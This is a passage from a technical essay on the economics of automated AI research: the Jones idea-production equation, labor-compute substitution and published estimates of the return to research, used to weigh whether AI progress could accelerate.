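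The same is true of the capability measure. If capability is defined as e raised to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it by 6.5 percent, and Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 percent more research effort per index point becomes 0.15 percent more effort for each 1 percent gain in capability. If capability is defined as e raised to a tenth of the index, the two numbers are 0.65 and 1.5. Neither number can be interpreted without the other, but their product is about 1 under both definitions.

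Only such products and ratios can be identified from data, and mixing units within one calculation gives wrong answers. Suppose efficiency across all stages of training grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, so the return to research is about 2.1. If inference efficiency grows only 3.2-fold a year, one percent more training efficiency corresponds to only about 0.5 percent more AI researchers. The product is then about 1.1, close to the dividing line of 1. Assuming instead that one percent more training efficiency gives one percent more AI researchers would put the product at 2.1 and suggest that progress will accelerate rapidly. Some of the remaining efficiency gain may make each AI researcher more skilled, which would raise the product, but that effect has to be estimated separately.

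The cancellation holds when A is replaced by a power of A, but not when it is replaced by its logarithm. Taking a power multiplies every growth rate by a constant, so an acceleration stays an acceleration. But if A triples every year, its natural logarithm rises by about 1.1 each year, which is a shrinking percentage of its level. A constant growth rate in A is therefore a falling growth rate in log A. Someone who says that AI progress is accelerating has to say on which scale, although a measure that reaches infinity in finite time does so on both.

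### What "ten times faster" means

The choice of scale also changes the meaning of the claim that AI could make research ten times faster. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is 1 today and would ordinarily reach about 3 in a year, and that its growth rate has been rising by a tenth each year.

| Output of research | Ordinary year | Ten times faster | Efficiency after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of A | Rises by 2 | Rises by 20 | 21 |
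| Logarithm of A | Triples once | Triples ten times | 59,049 |
| Growth rate of A | Growth rate rises by a tenth | Growth rate doubles | About 5 |

The growth rate in the last row rises steadily over the year, so it averages 1.5 times its starting value, and 3^1.5 is about 5.2.

Forecasters usually measure progress by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, so ten times faster means ten ordinary years of progress in one. Davidson's ceiling of 32 times today's pace uses this measure. Even one year at ten times today's pace would increase algorithmic efficiency by more than the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues estimate for 2012 to 2023.

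## Idea production when ideas get harder to find

A year at ten times today's pace would take far more than ten times today's research effort, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Most forecasters describe this with an equation from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the gain in algorithmic efficiency (A) per unit of time, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that depends on the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, the usual measure of the pace of progress:

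g = δ × R^λ / A^β

### What the exponents do

The parallel exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort raises the pace of idea production by 41 percent.

The parameter β measures idea difficulty, which Ord (2026) calls the fishing-out effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* because researchers find the easy ideas first. Tadepalli gives two examples from AI, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each can be discovered only once. The larger β is, the more each past gain slows the next one. If β were zero, past gains would not affect the pace of later ones, and if β were negative, they would increase it.

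If λ = 0.5 and the return to research (r = λ/β) is 1.2, then β is about 0.42, and each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by about a quarter if research effort stays the same. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) reports 1.2 as one estimate of r for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

With these values, a year of progress at ten times today's pace would raise A about 59,000-fold and make further progress about 97 times harder. To still be moving at that pace at the end of the year, R^λ would have to be about 970 times today's value. Since λ is one half, research effort would have to be about 950,000 times today's. In an ordinary year, when A triples, effort needs to grow only 2.5-fold to maintain today's pace.

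### Why constant effort stopped meaning constant growth

In many earlier growth models β was zero, so a constant number of researchers produced constant growth, and doubling their number permanently raised the growth rate. Jones called this prediction a "scale effect" and argued that it contradicted the record of the industrialized economies. The US researcher population grew 100-fold over seven decades, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. With β at zero and λ at 1, that increase would have raised annual growth from 2 percent to 200 percent.

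With a positive β, the growth rate stays constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which requires

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R

This is why A triples each year in the example only while effort grows 2.5-fold each year. If effort stopped growing, A would rise 2.5-fold in the next year, and after ten years it would be growing only about 22 percent a year. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on something outside it, such as population growth in Jones's paper.

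Other economists preserved a form of constant growth by assuming that a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products, so growth depends on the share of resources devoted to research. This assumption may suit an economy with millions of products, but it fits less well when a few laboratories are each improving one family of models.

AI laboratories have never held research effort constant. Their staff and chips have both grown two- to threefold a year or more, so their steady progress is compatible with ideas getting harder to find. That progress is also weak evidence about what would happen if growth in chips stopped.

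### A thousandfold rise in effort

Suppose research effort rises 1,000-fold overnight and stays there, and better algorithms don't yet add research labor. The pace of progress immediately rises by a factor of 1,000^0.5, or about 32. But A then climbs quickly, which makes ideas harder to find, so the pace falls.

| Time after the rise | A with today's effort | A with 1,000 times the effort | Ratio | Pace with 1,000 times the effort, relative to today |
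|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| One month | 1.1 | 6.7 | 6 | 14 |
| One year | 2.5 | 716 | 290 | 2.0 |
| Ten years | 62 | 156,000 | 2,500 | 0.2 |
| No limit | | | 3,981 | |

After a little over two years, the laboratory with 1,000 times the effort progresses no faster than it did before the rise. Its lead still grows, because with today's effort it would by then have slowed to about half that pace. To find how large the lead becomes, integrate the Jones equation over time, as Tadepalli does:

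A^β = (starting A)^β + β × δ × (sum of R^λ over time)

In the long run, the starting value no longer matters. Effort that is 1,000 times higher makes the sum 1,000^λ times larger, and raising it to the power 1/β makes A larger by a factor of 1,000^(λ/β), or 1,000^r. This factor is 3,981 with r = 1.2 and would be 32 with r = 0.5.

In the terms of *Growth* (Jones, 1998), a review of models of growth through ideas, this changes the long-run level but not the long-run growth rate. The ratio of the two exponents determines the size of the lasting lead, while λ determines the size of the initial jump. With λ = 1 and the same r, the pace would jump 1,000-fold instead of 32-fold, and A would rise about 3,600-fold in the first year, but the final lead would be the same.

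The thousandfold rise here is in research effort, but automation directly raises only labor. With fixed compute, a thousandfold rise in labor raises effort only 32-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 4.9-fold under CES with ρ = −0.4, which gives lasting leads of 63-fold and 6.7-fold. A laboratory that knew r precisely could still misjudge the gain by a factor of several hundred if it used the wrong production function.

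### Letting better algorithms add researchers

Suppose AI systems do nearly all the research labor, so that labor rises in proportion to A. Research effort then rises by an amount that depends on the production function. Let ε be the percentage by which effort rises when A rises one percent.

When A doubles, R^λ grows by a factor of 2^(λε) and A^β by a factor of 2^β. The pace is the first divided by the second, so it increases if λε is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition for progress to speed up:

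r × ε > 1

Acceleration sustains itself if this condition continues to hold as A grows. Cunningham and colleagues get the same result by adding the strengths of two feedback loops. Existing algorithms affect new discoveries directly, with strength 1 − β, and through research effort, with strength λε. Progress accelerates if (1 − β) + λε > 1.

The four production functions therefore differ only in ε. The table uses r = 1.2 and equal weights on labor and compute.

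| Production function | ε | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration | r × ε | Time for each doubling of A, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor only | 1 | r > 1 | 1.2 | 6 percent shorter |
| Cobb-Douglas, fixed compute | 1 − α | r(1 − α) > 1 | 0.6 | 12 percent longer |
| CES complements, fixed compute | Falls towards 0 | Never met | Falls from 0.6 towards 0 | 12 percent longer at first, 33 percent longer in the end |
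| CES substitutes, fixed compute | Rises towards 1 | r > 1 | Rises from 0.6 towards 1.2 | 12 percent longer at first, 6 percent shorter in the end |
| Any σ, experiments get cheaper in step with A | 1 | r > 1 | 1.2 | 6 percent shorter |

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for fixed compute. "Never met" assumes that β is positive. If β were negative, progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and no feedback from AI.

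Under Cobb-Douglas, fixed compute makes the condition much harder to meet. With equal weights on labor and compute, r has to exceed 2. The estimates of the compute weight α from OpenAI's spending ranged from 0.36 to 0.88, which would require r to exceed about 1.6 at the lowest estimate and 8.3 at the highest. An r of 1.2 would be enough only if α were below one sixth.

Forecasters who use these conditions can easily count the compute bottleneck twice. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 already includes a downward adjustment for limited experiment compute, so multiplying it by 1 − α would make that adjustment again. The Cobb-Douglas row needs an r that measures the return to labor and compute together, and its 0.6 only illustrates the formula.

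When labor and compute are complements, a small compute weight can still allow the temporary speed-up described earlier. With ρ = −0.4 and a compute weight of 0.1, the speed-up would last until AI labor had grown about 4.3-fold. Progress would then slow as effort approached its ceiling. Like the laboratory with a single rise in effort, this one would keep its lead while its progress continued to slow.

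The opposite pattern can occur when labor and compute are substitutes. With σ = 2, the pace falls until AI labor has grown 25-fold, then rises. An observer who measured the early slowdown might wrongly conclude that the feedback loop was too weak. The same early measurement is therefore compatible with either outcome, and only the trend in ε as labor grows would distinguish them.

### Experiments that also get cheaper

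The last row of the table uses the number of experiments on models of a fixed capability, as Davidson does, so both this number and AI labor double when A doubles. Under constant returns to scale, doubling both inputs doubles effort. The elasticity of substitution σ doesn't matter here because the ratio of the inputs stays the same.

This is the strongest answer to the claim that complementarity rules out a software-driven acceleration, but it holds only if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed for AI labor. There is no particular reason to expect that, because most experiments involve training models, while AI researchers mostly use compute for inference, and a technique that reduces the compute needed to run a finished model may not reduce the compute needed to train one.

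A more careful version therefore has two efficiencies, one for experiments and one for AI labor. Research effort improves both, but each has its own β and so its own return. Call these returns r_E and r_L. The condition for acceleration then depends on how the inputs combine:

- If labor and compute are complements, effort follows whichever input is growing more slowly, so both r_E and r_L have to exceed 1.
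- Under Cobb-Douglas, the weighted average α × r_E + (1 − α) × r_L has to exceed 1.
- If they are substitutes, effort follows the faster input, and only the larger of the two returns has to exceed 1.

Fixed compute is the special case in which the compute needed per experiment never falls and r_E is zero. The weighted average of the returns is then r_L(1 − α), as in the table. The smaller of the two returns is zero, so progress never accelerates when labor and compute are complements.

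Suppose AI labor becomes three times as efficient each year and r_L is 1.2. If the same research effort produced both this gain and the gain in experiment efficiency, the returns are proportional to the logarithms of the yearly gains. For experiments, Cunningham and colleagues cite yearly gains in pretraining efficiency of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale.

| Yearly gain in experiment efficiency | r_E | Complements | Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | Substitutes |
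|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Progress can keep accelerating only where the values in the last three columns exceed 1. When labor and compute are complements, the value is well below 1 if researchers learn mainly from small experiments. It is almost exactly 1 if experiments become cheaper as quickly as the largest runs do, and these rates are all too uncertain to tell which side of 1 it falls on.

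A laboratory would notice that experiments had become its bottleneck and could assign more researchers to making them use less compute. This would help for a time, but it would not change the long-run condition. Even if every researcher worked on experiment efficiency, with r_E below 1, each gain would add less effort than the next gain required. Moving chips from inference to experiments would help even less. In the imagined laboratory with 70,000 experiment chips and 20,000 inference chips, moving nine tenths of the inference chips would raise experiment compute by only 26 percent.

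Better algorithms alone don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. But if the laboratory kept the capability of its largest model constant and trained it with less and less compute, that number would rise in proportion to A.

In that case the laboratory would get a rapidly growing number of AI researchers who were no smarter than before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI systems would presumably work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient. The laboratory could also use the accumulated efficiency gains later for one very large training run, though its researchers might find that methods tuned on smaller runs didn't work at that scale.

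Tadepalli finds a similar rule for a different pair of factors, how cheaply AI systems do research tasks and how many of those tasks they can do. In his model, both have to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines whether progress accelerates.

### Why full automation doesn't settle it

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham and colleagues reply that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still prevent one. Good's argument shows that a feedback loop would exist, but not that each cycle would be faster than the last.

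Suppose a laboratory automates all its research, which multiplies its labor by 1,000, and r is 0.8. As before, better algorithms add more researchers. Compute for experiments is fixed, and labor and compute have equal weights wherever both count. The table gives the gain in A during the first year, when A would ordinarily triple.

| Production function | Gain in A in the first year |
|---|---|
| Labor only | About 660,000-fold |
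| Cobb-Douglas | About 24-fold |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | About 4.5-fold |

Research is fully automated in every row, and progress always slows after the initial jump because r is below 1. Even so, the first row shows more progress than many people would expect from an explosion, and it passes Davidson's test of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year. The last row shows barely more progress than an ordinary year.

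Whether acceleration sustains itself is therefore a separate question from whether there is a very large burst of progress. Acceleration sustains itself if r × ε stays above 1, while the size of the burst also depends on how much labor automation adds at the start and how hard the next improvements are. People who worry about what AI could do within a single year may care more about the burst, so a finding that r is slightly below 1 should not reassure them much.

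Progress can keep accelerating even when σ is below 1, if experiments get cheaper fast enough. The value of σ alone therefore doesn't determine whether progress accelerates, which also depends on the return to research and on how the cost of an experiment changes.

### How soon, and whether it reaches infinity

Even an r above 1 can mean a slow acceleration. In the labor-only case, if the pace starts at g and λ is greater than β, the time until it is ten times higher is

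0.9 / [(λ − β) × g]

With A tripling each year at the start, g is about 1.1. For r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly ten years. For r = 1.9 and λ = 1, it takes about 1.7 years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 and calculates that at those values, without other bottlenecks, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. An r at the top of that range can produce such a result on its own, but an r at the bottom also requires a higher λ or a faster start. If automation first multiplied the pace by ten, a further tenfold speed-up at the bottom of the range would take about one year instead of ten.

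Authors also define r differently. Ord defines it as the exponent on A once the feedback is included, 1 + λ − β. Growth still accelerates when r is above 1, because 1 + λ − β exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. But if λ = 0.5, an r of 1.2 under Ord's definition corresponds to a λ/β of about 1.7.

Taken literally, the equation implies that A reaches infinity on a particular date. At λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, the first doubling of A takes 7.4 months, the second 6.9 and the third 6.6. Each is about 6 percent shorter than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10.9 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Forethought expects r to fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, which would make the acceleration only the early part of an S-shaped curve.

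Ord also objects that A would not become infinite in finite time even if r never fell. The equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped to find the next one. In a real laboratory, AI systems have to find an improvement, build it into a successor and put the successor to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it has a minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. For A to become infinite by some date, generation times would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Training runs can currently take three months or more, which makes that unlikely, although improvements in how a finished model runs can reach its copies sooner.

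If AI labor stays constant during each generation and steps up at the end, the threshold for r is still 1, but exceeding it has a different result. In each generation, the Jones equation multiplies A^β by 1 plus a constant times A^(λ−β), and this factor grows with A only if r is above 1. When r is above 1, each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last, and progress speeds up without limit but never reaches infinity. Ord considers this the default outcome for a strong feedback loop.

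If each generation takes three months and the starting values are the same, the first generation improves A about 1.3-fold and the 43rd about 3.7-fold. By the date when the continuous equation reaches infinity, A would have risen about 16 billion-fold, compared with about 160,000-fold if it had kept tripling every year.

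## How economists estimate idea production from data

Forecasters take their values of λ, β and r from a small set of estimates. Economists developed the methods behind these estimates before modern AI, to measure what research adds to the output of firms and whole economies. Forecasters later applied the methods to chess programs and language models, usually with much less data.

### Research as a stock of capital

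Zvi Griliches set out the standard approach in a 1979 article, *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*. He treated knowledge as a kind of capital that a firm builds up by spending on research. It loses value as rivals copy it or newer knowledge replaces it, by convention about 15 percent a year:

knowledge capital this year = 0.85 × knowledge capital last year + this year's research spending

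If knowledge depreciates 15 percent a year, a firm that has always spent $100 million a year on research has about $667 million of knowledge capital. If it doubles its spending, the stock rises only 15 percent in the first year. Economists then estimate how much output rises when this stock rises one percent, with machines and ordinary labor held constant. Other studies use patents as the output. Jones's equation has no depreciation because a better algorithm stays better, even though the next improvement gets harder.

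Griliches also discussed most of the problems that still affect these estimates. Research raises output after an unknown lag. Firms benefit from knowledge that others produce, so their own spending understates the research behind their progress. Price statistics miss gains in quality, so a company that sells a much better computer at the old price seems to have made no progress. Firms also spend more on research when they expect it to succeed, so part of the correlation between research and output comes from the effect of expected success on spending. All of these problems apply to AI laboratories, which use each other's published methods and raise money for chips after a model does well.

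*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects older estimates, several of them from patents. In these estimates, one percent more research effort raises the flow of new ideas by 0.1 to 0.85 percent (λ). One percent more existing knowledge raises it by 0.02 to 1.44 percent, which puts β between 0.98 and −0.44. Some of the estimates therefore imply that ideas get harder to find, and others that they get easier. Patent counts are a poor measure of new ideas, however. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that a change in patent law can affect the number of patents even when research hasn't changed.

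Most of this work uses a single research input. Jakub Growiec, Peter McAdam and Jakub Mućk treat research equipment and researchers in the United States as two inputs and estimate a σ between them of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so they are mild complements. If σ is 0.75 and the weights are equal, even unlimited researchers using today's equipment would supply at most eight times today's research effort. Their estimate is close to the factory estimate of 0.7 and, unlike that one, concerns research. But most of the equipment is not chips, and the estimate is as hard to extrapolate as the factory one.

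### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) produced the best-known estimates of β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divide a technology's growth rate by the number of effective researchers working on it. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. If ideas were no harder to find than before, this measure of research productivity would stay constant.

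Their leading case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or steady growth of about 35 percent a year. The research effort behind it rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each effective researcher contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate at the end as at the beginning.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research effort on semiconductors rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 6.7 percent a year, while transistor density grew about 35 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 6.7 gives an r of about 5, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's estimate of r is about 0.32 if λ, the exponent on research effort, is 1. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, even though r was far above 1 in the first and far below 1 in the second.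 The finding that ideas get harder to find therefore can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, which depends on whether r is above 1.

Estimates of idea production depend on which research economists count. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't decide which research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs belonged in the total. Critics have objected to their choice of inputs, especially for Moore's law.

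Erdil and colleagues re-examined the US figures, which cover 66 yearly changes in productivity between 1948 and 2014. They estimate λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. Provided λ is positive, r is about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. But a statistical test could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The data are too weak to settle the question, because productivity and research effort both rose so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 66 observations carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones.

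### The growth-ratio shortcut

Jones's equation has three unknowns (δ, λ and β), so estimating them takes at least four measurements of algorithmic efficiency and a record of research effort between them. For most kinds of AI software there is only an average growth rate. Forecasters therefore use a shortcut, the steady-path rule that A grows r times as fast as research effort. Turned round, it gives

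r = g_A / g_R

where g_A and g_R are the growth rates of A and R. To see what happens off the steady path, take logarithms of Jones's equation for the growth rate and differentiate over time:

growth rate of g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A

The left side is zero only if A grows at a constant rate. If the pace of progress is changing, dividing by β × g_R gives the size of the error:

g_A / g_R = r − (growth rate of g_A) / (β × g_R)

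The ratio is too high when progress is slowing and too low when progress is speeding up.

Erdil and colleagues checked the shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with 255 usable measurements between 2013 and 2024. They count a gain of about 99 chess rating points as a doubling of efficiency, and use the number of tests per day on the project's testing platform as the input. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing 23 percent, so the growth ratio is about 2.4. Fitting the whole series gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15).

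The fitted exponents explain the gap. With 23 percent growth in testing and 55 percent growth in efficiency, they imply that the pace of progress was falling by about 16 percent a year, so Stockfish was far from a steady path. The ratio overstated the return to research because early gains were easy. The fit has its own weakness, because people may run more tests when the project is doing well. Erdil and colleagues found no suitable instrument, meaning something that changed the amount of testing without otherwise affecting progress.

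The shortcut should work better for AI laboratories than for Stockfish. Near a steady path, half of any gap between the actual and steady growth rates closes in about 0.69/(λ × g_R) years. This is nearly eight years for Stockfish and about a year and a half for a laboratory with a λ of 0.5 whose effort grows 2.5-fold a year. But this assumes that effort has grown steadily, and AI labor may now be growing much faster than before. If the pace of progress were rising by a tenth each year, a measured ratio of 1.2 would correspond to a true r of about 1.45, given a β of 0.42.

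### Growth in research effort from spending

The growth ratio needs g_R, but nobody observes research effort. For small changes, effort grows by the sum of each input's growth rate times its elasticity. By the budget argument used earlier for α, each elasticity equals the input's share of spending, so

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

where S is an input's share of research spending, and the inputs are human researchers (L), experiment compute (E) and inference compute for AI researchers (K).

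Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimate that OpenAI's staff grows about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold, and that compute makes up about two thirds of its research spending. These estimates imply that effort grows about 3.2-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, r is 0.95. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff, chips and efficiency all triple each year, so r is 1 whatever the shares are. They leave out growth in AI labor because they have no data on its share.

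Another way to estimate g_R, the growth rate of research inputs, is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. No existing price index suits AI research, since the price of compute falls quickly while wages don't.

As with α, the method fails when a laboratory can't buy as many chips as it wants, when it signed its chip contracts years ahead, or when its managers misjudge what each input is worth. In the last case, the shares still show what managers believe about marginal products, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, but they don't measure the marginal products themselves.

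The formula also becomes unreliable when shares change quickly. Suppose AI researchers' share of a constant research budget rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent in six months, at constant prices. Weighting the 100-fold growth in AI labor by its starting share gives a rise in effort of half a percent, while weighting it by its final share gives 58 percent. The true figure is probably in between, but the gap is so large that the method is useless for the period forecasters care about most.

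### Estimates for AI and other software

The table compares the published estimates of r. The ranges from Erdil and colleagues are 90 percent intervals, except for chess, where the range is a 95 percent interval that Tadepalli calculated from their standard error. Tadepalli's own range is also a 95 percent interval.

| Estimate | Output | Input or method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
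| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 |
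| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.1 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several software fields | Growth ratios | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Adjusted for scarce compute | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference efficiency | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pretraining efficiency | Staff and chips | 1 | None |

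Most central values are above 1, but the evidence is weaker than the count of eleven rows implies. Three rows are explicitly for computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues' growth ratios for four fields run from 1.45 to 4.17, nearly the same range as Eth and Davidson's. Only the chess estimate, which is the lowest, comes from a detailed time series.

Erdil and colleagues had one growth rate each for vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. They combined each rate with a prior, a probability distribution representing what they assumed beforehand, which they built around the growth ratio. Their central estimate for vision is therefore close to that ratio, at 1.44 compared with 1.45. Their method adds a sensible margin of error, but it can't detect the kind of mistake that the chess data revealed. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, rests on a statement in another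 paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues turned this into a doubling every two years.

The choice of input could change any of these estimates. Vision efficiency doubled every nine months, so a ratio of 1.45 means that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If ideas from the rest of machine learning also drove this progress, and the log of the number of authors in that wider group grew half as fast, the ratio would double to 2.9. A new field starts with few people, so narrow counts tend to grow faster and give a lower r.

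Calculations also use counts of papers and authors to measure different things. If the number of papers measures labor and compute combined, an r of 1.89 has to be multiplied by labor's share before it applies to a laboratory with fixed chips. With a Cobb-Douglas production function and a compute share of two thirds, r falls to 0.63, which is below 1, so progress slows down. If the count measures only people, it leaves out the growth in compute that helped them, and the estimate of r is too high. Either way, an r of 1.89 doesn't show that AI labor could sustain an acceleration on its own.

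The chess estimate has a similar problem because its input is the number of tests. It shows how efficiency responded to more tests, but doesn't separate out the contribution of the people who proposed them.

### Why the past can't separate labor from compute

AI laboratories that raise money usually hire people and buy chips at the same time. If both inputs grow smoothly, a statistician can estimate their joint effect on progress but not how much each contributed. Suppose staff grows at 0.85 a year in logarithms, research compute at 1.3 and algorithmic efficiency at 1.1, close to the figures above. Under Cobb-Douglas, any combination of r and the compute weight α fits this history if

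r × [1.3 × α + 0.85 × (1 − α)] = 1.1

| Compute weight (α) | r | r × (1 − α) | Progress after full automation with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | Speeds up |
| 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.70 | Slows down |
| 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.32 | Slows down |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 | Slows down, and extra labor adds nothing |

All four rows fit the past equally well. Progress speeds up only if α is below about 0.16, and the three growth rates are not enough to determine whether it is. In practice, forecasters choose α based on how managers divided their budgets, so the result depends on what those managers believed at the time.

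An economist would need data from a period when labor and compute didn't grow together, since more years of joint growth wouldn't help. One example is a year when chips were scarce for reasons outside the laboratory but hiring continued. Such a period would mainly identify α. Estimating σ would take a much larger change in the mix of inputs, because the competing formulas give nearly the same results when the mix changes little.

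Data from periods of steady growth likewise identify the ratio of λ to β but not λ itself, so economists can't use such data alone to estimate how much the pace of idea production initially jumps when labor suddenly rises.

### Randomized budgets and surveys of managers

To separate the effects of research labor and experiment compute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Promising projects would then not systematically get more of both, so differences in progress between teams would measure what each input adds. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment would be expensive.

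It would also leave some questions open. Teams in one company share code and ideas, so a well-funded team's discoveries would help the teams it is being compared with. An experiment of a few months would provide little information about β, because algorithms would not improve enough for ideas to become noticeably harder to find. It is also difficult to measure a team's contribution to the next large training run before that run happens.

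The cheapest proposal is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Under the CES formula, these three answers determine λ, α and σ at today's mix of inputs. The answer for doubling both gives λ directly, since effort then doubles. Under Cobb-Douglas, the factor by which progress rises when both inputs double equals the product of the factors for doubling each one alone. If the joint factor is larger than that product, labor and compute are complements, and if it is smaller, they are substitutes.

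Suppose a manager expects 1.2 times the progress with twice the researchers and 1.25 times with twice the compute. The product is 1.5.

| Expected progress with both doubled | λ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 times | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 times | 0.58 | 1 |
| 1.6 times | 0.68 | 0.55 |

A change in the third answer that most managers would consider a rounding error moves the estimate of σ from one that clearly implies substitutes to one that clearly implies complements. So a survey could give a useful estimate of λ, and perhaps of α, but it would need many careful respondents to estimate σ even roughly. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would distinguish the formulas better, though few managers have seen one.

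Cunningham and colleagues' third suggestion is to run the randomized experiment with AI labor instead of human labor. They propose this to save money, but it would also let a laboratory vary a team's labor nearly a thousandfold, far more than it could with people, while keeping the team's experiment chips fixed. This would test the production function much closer to the conditions under which the formulas disagree. The results would apply only to work that current agents can do, and the chips that run the agents would have to come from a separate budget.

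## From better algorithms to more capable AI and back

The conditions for acceleration given so far assume that better algorithms increase only the number of AI researchers, not their ability. In practice, laboratories also use better algorithms to train more capable AI systems, which then do better research.

Models that include this step have two stages. In the research stage, labor and compute produce algorithmic efficiency (A). In the training stage, algorithmic efficiency and training compute (T) produce capability (C), which improves the AI labor used in the research stage.

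### What a one-stage model hides

A model without the training stage leaves out training compute, which has driven much of the growth in capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and use Epoch AI's data to estimate how the index rises with training compute. If efficiency and training compute count equally, their estimate implies

index = 6.5 × ln(A × T) + constant

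Doubling either algorithmic efficiency or training compute adds about 4.5 points to the capability index. Tripling efficiency in a year raises the index by 7 points, and a 4.5-fold increase in training compute adds another 10. A laboratory that could no longer enlarge its training runs would therefore lose more than half of its yearly gain in capability, even if its researchers kept improving algorithms at the same rate. In a one-stage model, the laboratory's progress would not change.

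A one-stage model also fixes the strength of the feedback from better algorithms to research by assuming that, once AI does all the research labor, one percent more efficiency gives one percent more labor. In a two-stage model, the feedback depends on how much capability rises with better algorithms and how much research effort rises with capability. Forecasters can try to estimate both while people still do most of the research. Either link can also weaken on its own. For example, if models approached a ceiling on capability, algorithms could keep improving faster and faster while the models trained with them hardly improved.

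### The strength of the loop

Progress still speeds up when r × ε is above 1, where ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises one percent. With two stages, ε is itself a product, because efficiency raises capability and capability raises effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore write the condition with three terms:

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

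Both responses are elasticities. With a return of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the product exceeds 1 if the response of effort to capability is above 1/6.5, or 0.154. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the index, so each extra index point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent (17 percent if the gain compounds over the whole point). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research that much more productive.

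The comparison figure of 9 percent per index point is based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. It assumes that this gain built up over the 16 points since February 2025, when Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave roughly no gain. The response of effort is then 0.087, and the product of the three terms is 0.56. Research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

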